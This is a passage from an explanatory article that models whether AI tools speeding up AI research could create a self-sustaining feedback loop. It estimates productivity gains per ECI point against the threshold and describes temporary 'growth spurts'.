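where e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, and r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both have been tripling each year, so r is 1 and e must exceed about 0.15. If Anthropic adopted a model that was one ECI point better than the last, its research effort would have to rise by 15%.

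At that level, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the ECI by 0.065 points. This increases research effort by about 1%, which eventually produces another 1% improvement in algorithms, so the effect never dies out. If each ECI point increased research effort by less, each round of improvement would be smaller than the one before.

To estimate the real figure, the researchers compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 ECI points lower and came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point. To meet the condition, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

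Even 9% seems too high. The fourfold figure comes from the survey on Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, so the gain took more than 16 points. The survey also measures staff productivity rather than total research effort. If Redwood Research is right that a fourfold gain for staff increases research output only 2.15-fold, the 9% falls to about 5% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per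 point to increase as models improve.

A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% per point, each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. In this model, algorithmic progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback, as long as staff and computing power kept growing. At 5% per point, it would be about 1.5 times as fast. A company could therefore pass a policy threshold of twofold acceleration without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

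The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total computing from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times more efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think AI research tools may first speed up progress in narrow skills that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and do much less for the broader abilities that matter to the economy. An index mostly made of coding and mathematics tests would then show a larger acceleration than most users of AI would experience.
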